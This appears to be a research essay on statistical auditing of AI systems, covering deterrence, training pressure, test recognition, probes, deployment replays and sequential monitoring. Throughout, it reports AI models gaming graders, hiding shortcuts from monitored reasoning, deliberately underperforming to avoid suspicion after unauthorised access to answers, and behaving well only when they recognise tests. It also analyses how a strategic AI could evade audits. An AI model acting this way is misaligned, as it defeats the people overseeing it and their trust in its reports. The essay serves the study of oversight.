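The developer is in much the same position as the drug company, so the regulator could screen developers instead. Suppose an audit has a power of 63%, the maximum for an assistant that can't recognise tests and is indifferent to honest work. A developer that knew its assistant was dishonest would still have a 37% chance of approval. To deter that developer from applying, the audit would have to cost at least 37% of what the release was worth. If the power were 99.9%, a fee of 0.1% of the release's value would be enough.

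But developers often don't know whether their systems are dishonest, which is one reason for the audit. The AI may be the only party with that information, and it has no say in whether to apply. The 2025 paper by Shi and colleagues proposes giving applicants a menu of tests with different thresholds, costs and rewards, so that each applicant's choice reveals how confident it is. Such a menu could reveal a developer's doubts about its system but not what the system would do after release, so it would work best against a company that wanted to sell a product it already distrusted.

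### What an AI can lose

Penalties can deter people from lying even if the auditor checks very few claims. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) models people who gain a payment by making a false claim but pay a penalty if the auditor checks it. Lying stops being worthwhile when the probability of a check times the penalty at least equals the gain. If the gain is 1 and the penalty is 20, checking 5% of claims is enough to deter most people, so the auditor doesn't have to catch most liars.

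*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds penalties to strategic classification. In its example, a loan applicant can earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6 or invent assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses a further 2 if caught lying. If the lender checks 5% of asset reports, lying costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If the lender checks 40%, lying costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The applicant's best choice changes at 20%. A lender that checks often enough can therefore keep using information that is easy to fake.

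In theory, an auditor could check almost nobody and impose enormous penalties. Laws and people's limited ability to pay prevent this, and the risk of punishing the innocent should too. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm prefers severe penalties and few checks if it doesn't bear the harm of false accusations, while a planner who cares about everyone's welfare prefers milder penalties and more checks.

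A company can't fine an AI system, so the most obvious penalty is to withdraw it from use, which deters the system only if it wants to keep working. Suppose that a coding assistant gains 1 unit from planting a flaw and 0.002 units from doing a task honestly. The company checks a random share of its finished work and withdraws the assistant if it finds a flaw. With 10,000 tasks left, the assistant would lose 20 units by being withdrawn, so checking 5% of its work is enough to deter it. With 1,000 tasks left, it would lose only 2 units, and the company would have to check half.

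| Case | Gain | Loss if caught | Share the auditor must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed export from China, fine of ten times the turnover | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| The same, fine of five times the turnover | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Unpaid $5 toll in Virginia, with the maximum $100 fee | $5 | $105 | 4.8% |
| Coding assistant with 10,000 tasks left | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Coding assistant with 1,000 tasks left | 1 | 2 | 50% |
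| Coding assistant with 100 tasks left | 1 | 0.2 | no share is enough |

*The penalties for exports and tolls are examples from Das and colleagues. The figures for the assistant ignore any flaws that it hopes to plant later, which would give it another reason to avoid being withdrawn.*

The last row is a serious problem because companies often replace their models within months. An assistant that expects to be replaced soon has little to lose, however well it behaves. The company could still remove the gain from misbehaving by checking work and fixing any flaws before customers use it. An assistant that gains nothing from honest work can lose only the chance to misbehave later.

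A regulator can fine the developer, who may then test more carefully or delay a release. But the fine doesn't change what the AI itself stands to lose. It affects the AI only through the developer's response.

Withdrawing an AI has one advantage over punishing people. All copies of the AI run the same policy, so finding one planted flaw is enough reason to withdraw them all. Suppose the assistant plants flaws in ten of 10,000 tasks and the company checks 5% of all tasks. The chance of finding at least one flaw is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If ten taxpayers each cheated once at the same audit rate, the auditor would catch 5% of them on average and learn little about the others.

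Deterrence is also all or nothing when every copy of an AI runs the same policy. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a uniform audit rate deters the people with the most to lose but not the rest, so some gaming remains even under the best audit policy. If the auditor checks slightly fewer people, slightly more of them cheat. But a thousand copies of one assistant have the same preferences and the same amount to lose, so a slightly lower audit rate could make all of them start misbehaving.

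### The response that training produces

An AI can adapt to its auditors without deciding to, whereas a person usually finds out about an audit and then decides how to respond. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's outputs and make high-scoring ones more likely. Anything that tends to accompany a high score can become more common, even if the developers didn't intend to reward it.

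Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this process with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For any trait that one can measure in a model's outputs, the change in its average level T over one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where s is how strongly an output shows the trait, ω is the factor by which the step changes that output's probability, and Cov is the covariance between them. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the reader. A training step makes each of these answers 1.2 times as likely and all other answers 0.95 times as likely. The covariance is 0.04, so the share of flattering answers rises to 24%. If they kept the same relative advantage, they would make up about 72% of answers after ten steps.

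Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that learned to answer multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each question came with a hint about the answer, and the model's reward depended only on whether its answer was correct. Models whose hints were right at least half the time during training followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. The equation closely tracked how this habit grew.

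Habits like this may be predictable. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a behaviour gains weight in proportion to how common it already is and how much better than average it scores. In the report, a related equation fitted to a single training run predicted how much each part of the reward would rise, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

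*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. This complicates auditing, because varied training may help to produce a system that works out what any tester wants, even though varied tests are a good defence against a system that has memorised particular tests.

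Google found a model adapting to its grader in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the model's written reasoning too. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty on the reasoning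 probably caused the drop in mentions.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the model mentioned fell by about 10%, while the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would have thought the model was improving. The model didn't have to plan to hide anything for this to happen. Solutions that took a shortcut without mentioning it avoided the penalty, so training made them more common.

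Training can also make a model's behavior depend more generally on the grader's opinion. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which graders reward finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and a second copy on documents in which the reverse is true. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

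An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it believed graders rewarded completion, and 24% of the time if it believed they rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. In a separate set of coding tests, the models increasingly sided with graders over users and developers. Their choices changed much less when the conflict didn't involve a grader, so the late versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's wishes.

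More training of the same kind may not remove this tendency. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants scores as well as one that shares the developer's aims, so training on that score doesn't favor either. However, the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others, and the results don't show how much safety training would reduce it. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is good news if the models have become more honest, but a model that had become better at pleasing graders would also cheat less in tests.

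### Why performative prediction fits training better

In strategic classification, each person knows the rule, weighs the trade-offs and moves directly to the best response. Training instead makes many small changes to what the model already does, and the result can be far from the best response. In the arithmetic experiment, the best response to the reward was to solve the problems, but the models learned to follow hints.

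Performative prediction requires only a distribution map, so it applies even when nobody reasons about the rule. For a trained AI, the grader takes the place of the deployed model, and the AI's behaviour after training is the data. In Google's run, developers who looked only at the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen improvement and had no reason to change the grader. The grader would then have been stable in Perdomo and colleagues' sense, even though a different grader might have produced a more honest model.

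The basic theory still doesn't fit perfectly. It assumes behaviour depends only on the current grader, but a model can keep habits it learned from earlier ones. It also guarantees that retraining will settle down only if small changes in the grader have small effects. Training can magnify small changes because each step builds on the last. If 1% of outputs have some trait and each step raises the odds of the trait by 1%, 99.5% of outputs have it after 1,000 steps. If each step lowers the odds by 1% instead, the trait practically disappears. A developer who keeps correcting the grader might therefore cause a series of large changes in behaviour instead of gradually approaching a good grader.

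The best-response model becomes useful again once training has produced a system that tries to satisfy its grader. Højmark and colleagues changed only what the late version of o3 believed about graders, without rewarding it for acting on those beliefs, and its behaviour changed dramatically. Such a system had slowly learned to try to satisfy graders, and could then adapt to a new grader without being trained by it.

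### Where an AI is harder to audit, and where it is easier

A firm that cheats usually has to involve several employees, who may talk to investigators or leave incriminating emails. An AI can cheat without accomplices, and the closest thing it has to an internal document is its written reasoning, which can be incomplete. The two versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues examined most closely mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to please them in 39–42%. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns that several of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening.

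An AI can also disguise its results as carefully as a person can. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reviewers do much the same when they raise some scores to hide the ones they have lowered. But an AI's trick can spread much further, because every copy of the system may use it.

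The auditor's greatest advantage is being able to repeat an experiment on the same subject. An AI can start each run with no memory of the last, so the auditor can change one fact and attribute any consistent difference in behaviour to that change. Like the peer-assessment test, Højmark and colleagues' method tests whether behaviour depends on an incentive that should be irrelevant. An auditor studying people has to infer this from many individuals who differ in other ways, but an auditor studying an AI can give two copies opposite beliefs and compare them directly.

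This kind of test needs fewer runs when the AI is more strategic. To distinguish the early o3 version's rates of 40% and 24% with 95% power and a 5% false alarm rate, an auditor would need about 180 runs of each copy. For the late version's rates of 87% and 9%, the auditor would need about ten. The method also worked on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that other people had deliberately trained to cheat. Its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after that training.

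A capable model could still defeat the comparison by recognising that it is a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues try to avoid this by changing the model's beliefs through training, so that the prompt doesn't have to mention the grader's preferences. But a model may still infer from an odd choice between two coding styles that somebody is testing it.

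Auditors with access to the training process can also study an AI's response as it develops. They can measure which traits tend to accompany high rewards and look for the ones that are about to spread. Tax authorities have no comparable record of how taxpayers learned to cheat.

These advantages depend on access to the model. Giving a model new beliefs requires permission to train it, and estimating the Price equation requires the probabilities that successive versions assign to the same outputs. Developers can do both, but an outside auditor who can only submit questions and read the answers can't do either. They can still repeat a test with one detail changed, but the detail has to appear in the prompt, where the AI can notice it.

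## How many tests are needed, and what lowers the number

An outside auditor who can only submit tasks and read the answers can try to make up for a weak test by running it more times, but how well that works depends on how the AI responds. The table gives the number of tests needed for a 95% chance of catching an assistant that deliberately plants flaws in 0.1% of tasks.

| How the assistant responds | Unmistakable flaws | Flaws hidden among honest errors at 1% |
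|---|---|---|
| Recognises no tests | 2,995 | about 112,000 |
| Recognises 90% of tests | about 30,000 | about 10.8 million |
| Recognises 99% of tests | about 300,000 | about 1.07 billion |
| Recognises all tests | no number suffices | no number suffices |
| Adjusts its flaw rate to the size of the audit | no number suffices (power stays near 63%) | no number suffices (power stays near 43%) |

*The assistant passes every test it recognises and plants flaws in 0.1% of its other tasks. In the last row it recognises no tests, chooses its own rate and gains nothing from honest work. The right-hand column allows 5% false alarms.*

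In the last row, a larger audit doesn't lower the assistant's chance of escape, because the assistant responds by planting fewer flaws. The company needs a different target, and can instead decide how much harm it will tolerate from an assistant that passes. If the limit is flaws in 0.1% of tasks, 999 tests are enough for unmistakable flaws and about 21,000 for deniable ones. These numbers are smaller than those in the first row because the standard is lower. A misaligned assistant still passes 37% or 57% of the time, but then does limited damage. Even this standard requires more tests if the assistant has clues about which tasks are real. If every task carries a sign that is right 90% of the time, the 999 tests become 8,999.

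All these figures are for independent tests, but prompts from the same template tend to get similar answers. As a first approximation, Kaur applies a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. An audit of 2,995 tests is then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the auditor would need about 10,200 tests to match 2,995 independent ones.

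### What an affordable audit can establish

Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of an audit as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a system is unsafe, given the auditor's budget. For a clean record on n tests, the odds are multiplied by

[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ,

where p is the harm rate of an unsafe system and rp is the lower rate of an acceptable one. Kaur mostly sets r to one half. A clean record on AdvBench's 520 prompts then lowers the probability that a system is unsafe from 50% to about 7% if the two rates are 1% and 0.5%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it lowers the probability only to 44%.

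How much evidence an auditor should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the system is unsafe. To justify release, a clean test record must lower those odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 tests if the harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

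With a budget of 100,000 tests, a clean record cannot even halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 14 in a million. Kaur argues that below that rate, regulators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other kinds of evidence. But the threshold depends on the budget, and automated grading has made large samples much cheaper. With 700,000 tests, about the size of a sample that OpenAI used in 2026, the threshold falls to 2 in a million. A stricter scoring rule can also help by counting borderline answers as failures, which raises the rate that the audit has to detect.

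Public benchmarks are much smaller than either budget. Kaur examined eight, and seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to catch a 1% harm rate with 95% power, but none has the 2,995 needed for a rate of 0.1%. StrongREJECT, with 313 prompts, would miss a system with that lower rate 73% of the time. The largest of the eight, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, would miss it 12% of the time. Even that figure overstates SafetyBench's ability to detect harm, because the benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions about safety and does not try to provoke harm.

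Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, which is harder than showing that its harm rate is low. If the harm rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, the eight benchmarks have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the improvement. For an 80% chance, the developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model.

A larger budget does not help when the AI adopts one policy for the whole audit, a case Kaur describes. The argument rests on the *data processing inequality*, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information to it. Suppose a dishonest assistant has a 90% chance of realising it is being audited and, if it does, behaves perfectly until the end. At least 90% of such assistants will produce a clean record, however long the audit is. A clean record can therefore lower the probability the company assigns to dishonesty only from 50% to about 47%.

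### Procedures that separate safe from unsafe systems

One attempt by a skilled tester can provide as much evidence as thousands of benchmark prompts. Kaur compares how often a procedure draws harmful behaviour out of unsafe systems and out of acceptable ones. Suppose a red-teaming campaign draws out harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign finds none, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, since (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) is one ninth. A benchmark distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% needs about 4,400 prompts with no harmful response to provide the same evidence.

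Developers often report only their attacks' success rate, which is not enough to determine how strongly a failed attack suggests that a system is acceptable. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five failures provide slightly less evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. If it succeeded against 90% of both, its failures would provide no evidence.

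The auditor also has to count each campaign as one trial, even if the tester sends 100 messages, choosing each one in light of the previous answer. Counting those messages as 100 independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared notes.

To measure the 90% success rate, the auditor needs a reference model that is known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. A strategic AI can undermine this method if it recognises campaigns that the reference model does not. Suppose the AI recognises 90% of campaigns and behaves like an acceptable system in those. The campaign then succeeds only 18% of the time, and one failure lowers the odds by about 9%. The auditor would need 24 failed campaigns to get as much evidence as one seemed to provide. Even this calculation assumes that the AI's chance of recognising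 each campaign is independent of the others.

### Looking inside the model

Srivastava's limits on finding rare triggers do not constrain an auditor who can read the model's activations and train a *probe*, a classifier that guesses whether the model has reacted to a trigger. The quality of the probe, γ, is the share of triggers it detects plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. A probe that is right about 75% of each has a γ of 0.5, and one that guesses has a γ of 0. To estimate a model's average loss in real use to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most η, Srivastava's theorem calls for

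m ≥ (18 / (γ²ε²)) ln(12/η)

samples from tests and the same number from real use. If γ is 0.5 and both ε and η are 5%, that is about 158,000 of each.

This is a lot of data for an estimate with an error of five percentage points, which is 50 times the flaw rate in the table. Reducing the error to 0.1 points would raise the number to about 395 million. The bound is also less secure when triggers are rare, because the correction in Srivastava's proof for an imperfect probe's mistakes is exact only if half of the inputs are triggers and the probe is equally accurate on triggers and non-triggers.

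An auditor who only wants to know whether triggers occur can simply count the probe's alarms. Suppose 0.1% of real inputs are triggers. A probe that is right 75% of the time raises false alarms on 25% of the other inputs, and the triggers raise the overall alarm rate by only 0.05 percentage points. By the handbook formula for a one-sided test, the auditor needs about 8.1 million real inputs to detect that increase. A probe that catches only 50.1% of triggers but raises false alarms on just 0.1% of other inputs has the same γ and needs about 54,000. For rare misbehaviour, avoiding false alarms therefore matters much more than catching every trigger. The auditor must also know the false alarm rate very precisely, or a small error in it will look like misbehaviour.

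Both methods need inputs from real use, which do not exist before a model's release. Srivastava shows that using substitute data can add an error as large as the total variation distance between that data and real use, multiplied by the extra loss on triggers. A distance of 1% could therefore add an error of one percentage point, ten times the flaw rate in the table.

A probe can also fail because the model represents its triggers in an unfamiliar way. The randomly scattered triggers in Srivastava's proof form no cluster among the model's features, so methods that look for clusters of activations would miss them. An auditor who measured the probe's quality on a model with known triggers would then overestimate it. If γ were really 0.1 instead of 0.5, the auditor would need about 3.9 million samples instead of 158,000, and if γ were zero, no number would be enough. Developers could cause this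 problem by penalising a model whenever the probe raises an alarm. Training might then favour misbehaviour that the probe misses, much as Google's accidental penalty favoured shortcuts that the model did not mention.

### Replaying real conversations

Before releasing a model, a developer can replay users' conversations with its predecessor and have the new model write the last reply. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models and used AI graders to measure 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

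Williams and colleagues also searched for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. This requires a larger sample, because an auditor who doesn't know what to look for may overlook a single example. They assumed that their automated search would find anything that appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could then be 95% confident of finding up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, as long as each occurred in at least 0.003% of conversations. By the same standard, finding new kinds that occur in 0.1% of conversations would take a sample of about 20,000, compared with 2,995 for a known and unmistakable kind.

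Replays are most valuable because models rarely recognize them as tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether they came from an evaluation. It identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of traditional test, but it also classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests. Its rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations, or at most about 14%. If an assistant behaved perfectly whenever it would classify a task as a test, catching unmistakable flaws at the 0.1% rate would take at least 272,000 traditional tests but no more than about 3,500 replays. This comparison is rough because the researchers had asked GPT-5.2 to look for signs of a test.

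When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the real product, which a larger sample would not have removed.

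Outside auditors do not have a developer's private conversations, but they can use public ones. Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data, but were still accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one.

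Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools. Letting an unreleased model use the real tools could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. A GPT-5.4 judge that had to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

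Replays still have limits that a strategic AI could exploit. An AI that waits for a rare, unmistakable opportunity may fail no more than once in 10 million conversations, and a failure at that rate has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The graders also need the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception. And a replayed conversation still contains the old model's messages, which Li and colleagues found can affect whether a model thinks the conversation is a test.

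A model can sometimes recognize a test from the task itself. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so closely that the best model they tested could tell simulated sessions from real ones only 62% of the time on ordinary tasks. The models were much better at telling them apart when the task gave them a chance to sabotage safety research, often because they noticed how sensitive the work was. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models, but acknowledge that a model might attempt it only when highly confident of escaping detection.

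They also argue that suspicion caused by the task doesn't necessarily invalidate a test, because an AI that would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use should behave the same way there. This is a good reason to worry less about suspicion that is equally common in both settings. But the argument fails if the AI can find better evidence of whether it is being tested when it is in real use, for example by checking whether its work has changed anything outside the conversation.

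### Auditing over time

An auditor can continue testing after release. Repeating an ordinary significance test every day would eventually flag many honest systems by chance, but a sequential test avoids this. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by the likelihood ratio of each result. If a dishonest system has a flaw rate of 1.1% and an honest one has a rate of 1%, each flaw multiplies the score by 1.1 and each clean program multiplies it by about 0.999. The auditor flags the system if the score reaches a set threshold. Continuous monitoring doesn't need a second threshold for clearing the system.

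*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a score of this kind for monitoring an AI's progress through a single task. If the auditor raises an alarm only when the score reaches 1/α, the probability of a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitoring lasts. For a 5% limit, the threshold is 20. A dishonest assistant with a flaw rate of 1.1% reaches it after about 61,000 programs on average, compared with the fixed sample of 112,000. If the assistant recognises 90% of tests and the auditor adjusts the score for this, the average is about 5.9 million instead of 10.8 million. Sequential testing saves almost half of the tests in both cases, but recognition still increases the number needed a hundredfold.

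The score works badly if the auditor expects the wrong flaw rate. If the assistant's rate is 1.05%, a score designed for 1.1% hardly grows on average. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) address this in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* by averaging scores designed for deviations of many different sizes. Their method monitors players in repeated games, and they prove that its detection time grows roughly with the inverse square of the deviation, as the required size of a fixed sample does. They found the same pattern in a simulated chase without giving the monitor the size of the deviation. They assume that the deviation stays constant and leave agents that respond to being detected for future work.

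Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate companies that try to evade repeated audits. The simulation has 12 rounds, modelled on the six-monthly reports that large online platforms must publish under EU law. In each round, the company reports one number, such as a measure of how fairly it moderates content. If the auditor checks that round, it learns the true number and raises an alarm when the reported number differs from it by more than sampling error would explain.

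Burnat and Davidson compare five company tactics and five audit policies. The company can exaggerate every report by five percentage points, report the best of five estimates, or report figures that are two rounds old. It can also exaggerate only in rounds it knows the auditor will skip, or base an exaggerated report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. The auditor can check one round, every third round, or four randomly chosen rounds. It can also combine checks every third round with a minimum sample of 500 cases, or check occasionally until it finds a suspicious gap, then audit every round.

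| Company's tactic | Every third round | Four random rounds, announced in advance | Every third round, with a minimum sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always exaggerates | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Reports the best of five estimates | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Exaggerates only in unaudited rounds | never | never | never |
| Exaggerates and uses a small sample | never | never | 2.0 |

*Average number of rounds before the auditor detects the tactic, over 30 simulated runs.*

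A small sample can hide exaggeration because it widens the margin of error. When the true value is near 50%, the auditor tolerates a difference of about 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100, so a five-point exaggeration goes undetected in the smaller sample. Requiring a minimum sample size prevents this, but it would also flag a company that honestly had few cases. Auditing more often after a suspicious gap takes four rounds to catch a company that always exaggerates, and it doesn't catch one that is honest whenever it expects an audit.

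Keeping the random schedule secret makes a large difference. Burnat and Davidson tried two tactics for a company that does not know which rounds the auditor will check. If the company always exaggerated, the auditor caught it after 1.3 rounds on average. If it guessed the schedule and exaggerated only in the rounds it expected to go unchecked, the auditor caught it after 2.1. Both tactics failed in all 30 runs. However, the companies do not choose their tactics to maximise any payoff, and a more careful company could do better. An exaggeration of three points would usually stay within the margin of error, so no schedule would expose it.

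A secret schedule also protects the auditor only if the audited party can't recognise an audit when it happens, because an AI that can tell which tasks are audits doesn't need to know the schedule.

### Varying the AI's belief about being tested

An auditor that cannot make a test fully convincing can still present the same tasks in versions that look more or less like a test and compare the AI's behaviour. Such comparisons can require few runs when the effect is large. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments with beliefs about graders, about ten runs of each copy were enough to expose the late version of o3.

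Auditors need far more runs to detect flaws that are rare and easy to pass off as honest mistakes. Suppose one version of a task makes an assistant behave as if it were in a test 90% of the time, and another version does so 15% of the time. If the assistant deliberately plants flaws in 0.1% of the tasks it treats as real, its flaw rates in the two versions differ by only 0.075 percentage points. If honest errors occur in 1% of programs, the auditor needs about 400,000 programs in each version for 95% power and a 5% false alarm rate. If the second version instead makes the assistant behave as if it were in a test 55% of the time, the number rises to about 1.8 million.

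*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models put the chance that they were being evaluated at 15% to 55%, even after a system prompt told them that they were deployed. With an empty system prompt, they were about as suspicious or more so, which means they did not assume by default that their situation was real. An auditor therefore can't treat telling a model that it is deployed as a substitute for real deployment.

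If the auditor already knows the honest error rate, testing only the more realistic version would take fewer programs than comparing the two versions, about 154,000 when the assistant is suspicious 15% of the time. The comparison doesn't require the auditor to know that rate, because honest errors affect both versions equally. This is useful for a new kind of task, where nobody has measured the error rate of an honest system.

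An honest assistant might also check its work more carefully when a task looks like an exam, so a difference between the versions does not prove bad intentions. The auditor can look at which kinds of flaws become more common when the task doesn't look like an exam. Careless mistakes should increase roughly equally whoever benefits from them, while deliberate sabotage should favour one of the assistant's goals.

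Finding no difference is even harder to interpret. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and behaving differently because of it are largely separate traits, so a change in a model's statements about its situation does not guarantee that the comparison has affected its behaviour. A capable AI may also realise that someone is comparing versions of the test and behave well in both. If it misbehaves only after finding proof that its situation is real, making a test somewhat less suspicious will not change its behaviour, and the comparison will have no power at any sample size.
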